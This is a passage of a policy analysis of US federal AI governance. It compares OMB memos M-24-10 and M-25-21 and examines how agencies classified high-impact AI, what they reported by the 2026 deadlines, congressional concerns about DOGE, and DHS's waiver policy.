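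Overall, the tool is wrong about 7% of these applicants, which might look acceptable. M-24-10 required the agency to compare the groups, so it should have found that qualified people in group B were three times as likely to receive a wrongly low score. The agency also had to consider whether gaps in the records were acting as a proxy. It had to mitigate any disparity that amounted to harmful bias or reduced equity, even if the disparity was lawful. For example, it could have requested missing records before scoring a claim. If that brought group B's error rate down to 5%, 200 fewer qualified people would receive a wrongly low score.

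Under M-25-21, the agency could report the 7% figure and never compare the groups. Careful staff might still compare them when they assess the effects on civil rights. But a lawyer who followed the executive order could advise that the disparity was not unlawful discrimination, because nobody intended it. The memo would allow the agency to fix the disparity, but would not clearly require it to. Appeals would correct some errors, but a claimant who sees only their own file is unlikely to discover the pattern.

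### What merging the categories explains

The White House says the government must keep strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties as it adopts AI. The law firm Mintz (2025) also concluded that the memos preserved certain safeguards in these areas. The memos' text gives this position some support, since agencies must still assess effects on civil rights, watch for violations of civil-rights law and offer human review.

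Merging the categories extended the protections in one respect. M-24-10 required appeals and public feedback only for rights-impacting AI, while M-25-21 requires them for all high-impact AI, where appropriate. The practical gain is probably small, because safety systems such as those that control dams rarely make decisions about individuals.

Agencies must also obey the Constitution and civil-rights statutes regardless of OMB's memos. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and claimants may struggle to prove a disparity that the agency never measured. The Supreme Court has held since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976 that unequal effects alone do not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Some disparities that M-24-10 required agencies to mitigate may therefore be lawful.

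The merger explains why OMB removed the second monitoring instruction and the repeated order to stop using AI that does not comply, and why a healthcare entry that appeared in both old lists now appears once. It does not explain why OMB removed election systems, emotion detection or child welfare from the list, because a merged list could have included them.

It also does not explain why OMB dropped the rules on notice, opt-outs, proxy checks and comparisons between groups. These rules applied only to rights-impacting AI, but so did the right of appeal, which OMB extended to the new category. OMB kept the appeals rule but dropped the rules on individual notice and opt-outs, which came just before and after it in M-24-10.

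## Accountability: congressional concerns and the first year of implementation

The safeguards that OMB kept protect people only if agencies apply them. As soon as the memos came out, Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said in FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* (2025) that the guidance kept the core requirements "on paper", but that it remained to be seen how faithfully agencies would follow them. He worried most that DOGE, which reportedly planned to use AI, might ignore the rules. OMB did not immediately tell FedScoop how the memos applied to DOGE.

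Anex-Ries soon raised a second example, an agreement by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to share tax information with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) about people suspected of being in the country without documentation. He told Axios that the agreement largely lacked the protections OMB requires for AI in immigration decisions. It mentioned AI only briefly, in a clause about telling the IRS's safeguards office when tax information was used for AI. A Treasury spokesperson replied that the agreement set up a clear and secure process and was based on existing legal powers.

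This criticism went further than the evidence. OMB's rules apply to an agency's use of an AI system, so a data-sharing agreement can leave out the safeguards without breaching M-25-21. DHS would breach the memo if it relied on an untested matching tool to decide whom to pursue. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, only predicted that AI would "probably" help match names to tax records.

### The House Democrats' letter

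On April 16, 2025, 48 House Democrats wrote to Vought about DOGE. In the letter, published by Rep. Don Beyer's office (2025), they relied on press reports for three main allegations:

- A DOGE staff member who also worked for Musk's company SpaceX had built an AI assistant for DOGE on Grok-2, a model from Musk's company xAI, and hosted it on an outside website.
- Musk's team at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had used AI to analyse emails in which federal workers described their week's work.
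- Someone had fed sensitive Education Department data into an AI system, including personal information about people who manage grants.

The lawmakers feared security breaches and thought Musk's companies could profit from the data. They asked Vought to stop any use of AI that broke existing law or lacked approval from FedRAMP (the government's security programme for cloud services) or an equivalent process. They also asked him not to use AI to decide which civil servants to dismiss. They requested answers by April 25 to eleven questions, including whether AI had recommended dismissals or contract decisions and whether anyone had used non-public data to train outside models.

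The letter discusses the new memos in only a few lines. The lawmakers credited them with keeping some protections for data security and privacy, including the limit on training commercial models with non-public data, and with treating federal employment decisions as high-impact. They accused DOGE of falling short of the Biden-era memos. The letter is therefore evidence that the lawmakers distrusted how the administration was using AI, but not that they thought the new rules were too weak.

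*Dozens of lawmakers question DOGE's use of AI* (FedScoop, 2025) cites a source at GSA who said the lawmakers had raised two separate issues: how officials use AI to make decisions, and whether they put federal data into unauthorised systems. M-25-21 mainly concerns the first. OMB states that the memo does not cover general questions about federal information systems, so the second issue depends more on privacy and security law.

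Democrats on the House Oversight Committee also asked 24 agencies to document that any use of AI was legal, protected data and did not enrich Musk. Gerry Connolly, the committee's senior Democrat, used the memo to criticise the administration rather than objecting to the memo itself. He told Axios that using AI on social media and tax data for immigration enforcement would contradict the administration's own guidance.

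The congressional record is one-sided. FedScoop and Axios reported no reply from Vought and no Republican view of the memos. The AI use case inventories cannot settle the allegations either, because they do not account for AI deployed through DOGE, as Brookings notes.

### The argument about discretion

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, published a broader criticism. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, argues that M-25-21 leaves too many decisions to individual agencies. They decide which uses are high-impact, choose an internal reviewer, approve pilots and grant waivers. Agencies with money and technical staff can do this well, but others may struggle, including some whose tools most affect poor or marginalised people. How well the rules protect someone could depend on which agency handles their case.

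Langevin also gives the case for agency discretion. A tool that helps doctors can cause different harm from one that helps police, so agencies need to assess risks in context. Central compliance rules can also slow experiments. Agencies already face a considerable burden. By July 2025, GAO had counted 94 AI requirements that applied across the government or had government-wide implications.

She answers that different risks do not require different procedures. A hospital and a border agency need different tests, but they could request waivers through the same process. The distinction is sensible, since a common process would not stop either from designing its own tests.

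She is less convincing when she says M-25-21 allows waivers on broader grounds than M-24-10 did, because both memos allow them on the same two grounds. Compliance was also uneven before M-25-21. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI rules.

An early test was the September 30, 2025 deadline for agencies to publish their compliance plans. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor an AI strategy. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown, though it began the day after the deadline. The plans also differed in detail. The Transportation Department described a dedicated review committee and a tracking system, while the Securities and Exchange Commission still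 had to develop a waiver process.

### Which uses agencies called high-impact

Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact in the 2025 inventory, 12% of the total. In 2024 they had put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the two older categories. Part of the fall in the share is due to NASA's newly reported research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

The table uses counts that AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* compiled from OMB's data.

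| Agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

These agencies do different work, but that does not explain all the variation. Veterans Affairs classed a voice bot for its call centres and a tool that summarises clinical data as high-impact, according to Government Executive (2026). FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reported that HHS did not do the same for a planned tool that would "do the first cut at scoring" essays by applicants for health scholarships. An applicant could miss out on a scholarship because of a low first score, so the tool seems to need safeguards at least as much as the voice bot.

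Most systems that Brookings could trace from one year to the next stayed in the stricter category. Of those that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law-enforcement tools, including some that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Eight other uses became high-impact for the first time. These figures are evidence against a mass removal of safeguards, although Brookings could not match systems that agencies had renamed.

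Another 110 uses fell within OMB's list of presumed high-impact AI, but agencies decided they did not meet the definition. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 such uses at DHS in January. One was a tool from the data company Palantir that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers extract information from warrants and criminal records. DHS argued that the tool only produced standardised addresses and that these were not a principal basis for any decision.

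Agencies often gave that reason, and it is difficult to check. Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that officials would find it much easier to say whether AI was part of a decision than whether it was a principal basis for one. OMB also wrote "a" principal basis, so a tool can qualify even if officials consider other evidence.

Offices within the same department have classified similar tools differently. Brookings found that ICE exempted tools whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, also part of DHS, labelled similar tools high-impact. Two Justice Department offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been linked to decisions on early release. These cases support Langevin's argument better than the differences between agencies do, because a difference in mission cannot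 explain why a department would classify the same tool in two ways.

OPM gave its own interpretation in an August 27, 2026 memo, covered by FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). It advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, because the justification for the decision comes from an official who independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the AI's work. Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool could strongly influence who gets hired, by summarising and recommending candidates, without being subject to any of the minimum practices.

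Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on what the official reviews. If software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 files, the recruiter may judge those 50 independently, but the ranking alone eliminates the other 1,950. By OPM's own reasoning, this use should count as high-impact, but an agency that relied on the general advice could miss it. The House Democrats had credited the memo with covering this kind of employment decision.

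### The April 2026 deadline

The April 3 deadline for applying the minimum practices followed a similar one that M-24-10 had set for December 2024. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard entries for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
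| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two deployed Microsoft Copilot tools |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
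| State | Retired one use and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, DHS | Posted no update and did not reply to FedScoop |

Some of the reclassifications were probably reasonable, because a general office assistant such as Copilot is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about people's rights unless staff use it that way. The silence from the Justice Department and DHS matters more, because together they account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. DHS had been operating under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that as an excuse because agencies had known the date in advance.

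FedScoop found only one waiver, in which the Energy Department waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

The near absence of waivers could mean that agencies are meeting the requirements, or that they are avoiding safeguards by reclassifying uses, which is easier. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and yearly renewal. Reclassifying a listed use requires only a written explanation and a published summary, and it removes all the minimum practices. Anex-Ries said HHS's published justifications were only two sentences long. Reclassifications are therefore a better place than waivers to look for weak enforcement.

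### Missing information and non-compliance

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. This is a serious failure of transparency, but it does not mean that agencies failed to protect people in 85% of cases. Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as "in process", and the 2025 inventories were due before the April deadline.

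According to AI Analytics, agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and testing in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318. They reported an established appeals process for only 16. AI Analytics treats a blank as "not stated" rather than "no", and many blanks were allowed because OMB required these answers only for fully deployed uses. Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of all high-impact uses, added its safeguard entries in an April update, so its earlier filing may account for many of the gaps.

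Evidence of non-compliance is stronger when an agency's own records show a high-impact tool in use after April 3 without a required safeguard. The EPA's deployed tool appears to fit this description. NASA said proper safeguards were in place, but its own inventory showed the independent review as incomplete.

ICE agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, in May 2025. In January 2026, more than two months before the deadline, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring rules and had not established a fail-safe or an appeals process. DHS then posted no update until July, so the public could not tell whether the app met the requirements in April.

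### Homeland Security after the deadline

DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard information in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the update also changed the status of several tools. Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. ICE reclassified its licence plate tracking tool as a pilot, although the tool had been in use since September 2025, and deleted the safeguard information for it too.

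The licence plate change deserves particular scrutiny because only pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. ICE published no explanation of how a tool that had been running for months qualified.

Other changes were more encouraging. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. It also retired an AI tool that screened job applicants' CVs. DHS gave no reason for retiring either tool, so it is unclear whether OMB's deadline influenced the decision. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one of its screening tools as high-impact. Anex-Ries credited DHS with updating its inventory during the year but asked which safeguards had been in place between April and July.

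A new DHS directive took effect in September 2026. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI. Tom Bowman of CDT objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that these waivers need no independent review, public notice or expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, feared that a chief AI officer could always find a justification for a waiver.

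Waivers under the directive must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices should still apply. Protections that DHS added itself, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, are at greater risk. OMB's conditions and publication requirement for waivers cover only the minimum practices, so they would not apply to a decision to lift that ban.

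### Staff, resources and gaps in the guidance

Langevin argues that compliance plans cannot work without people to carry them out. She notes that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025 and that the government cut entire digital teams, including DHS's AI Corps. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring instead. Rojas was speaking about AI tasks in general, so his remarks do not show that his department has broken the rules. But high-impact AI still requires human oversight, which understaffed agencies will find harder to provide.

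Resources do not fully explain the first year's results. Langevin describes DHS as having relatively strong AI governance, yet it missed the deadline by months. Veterans Affairs had far more high-impact uses to document but filed on time. The priorities of an agency's leaders may matter as much as its capacity.

In his April 2026 study, *One-Year Retrospective on the Federal Government's Implementation of Updated AI Guidance*, Anex-Ries reached a verdict similar to his first. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) summarised his finding as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". He blamed the gaps on fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure at a time when agencies were rapidly adopting AI. The conflicting classifications at Justice and DHS are good evidence that the requirements were unclear.

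Even full compliance would leave some risks unaddressed. GAO (2026) reported in March that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges identified by a panel of experts. The review covered both 2025 memos and older policies, according to Biometric Update's *Key privacy gaps in Washington’s AI policy not addressed, audit finds*. GAO suggested that OMB issue more guidance and use the council of chief AI officers to share good practice. Because GAO assessed OMB's instructions rather than whether agencies had followed them, the evidence on compliance still comes mainly from the agencies themselves.
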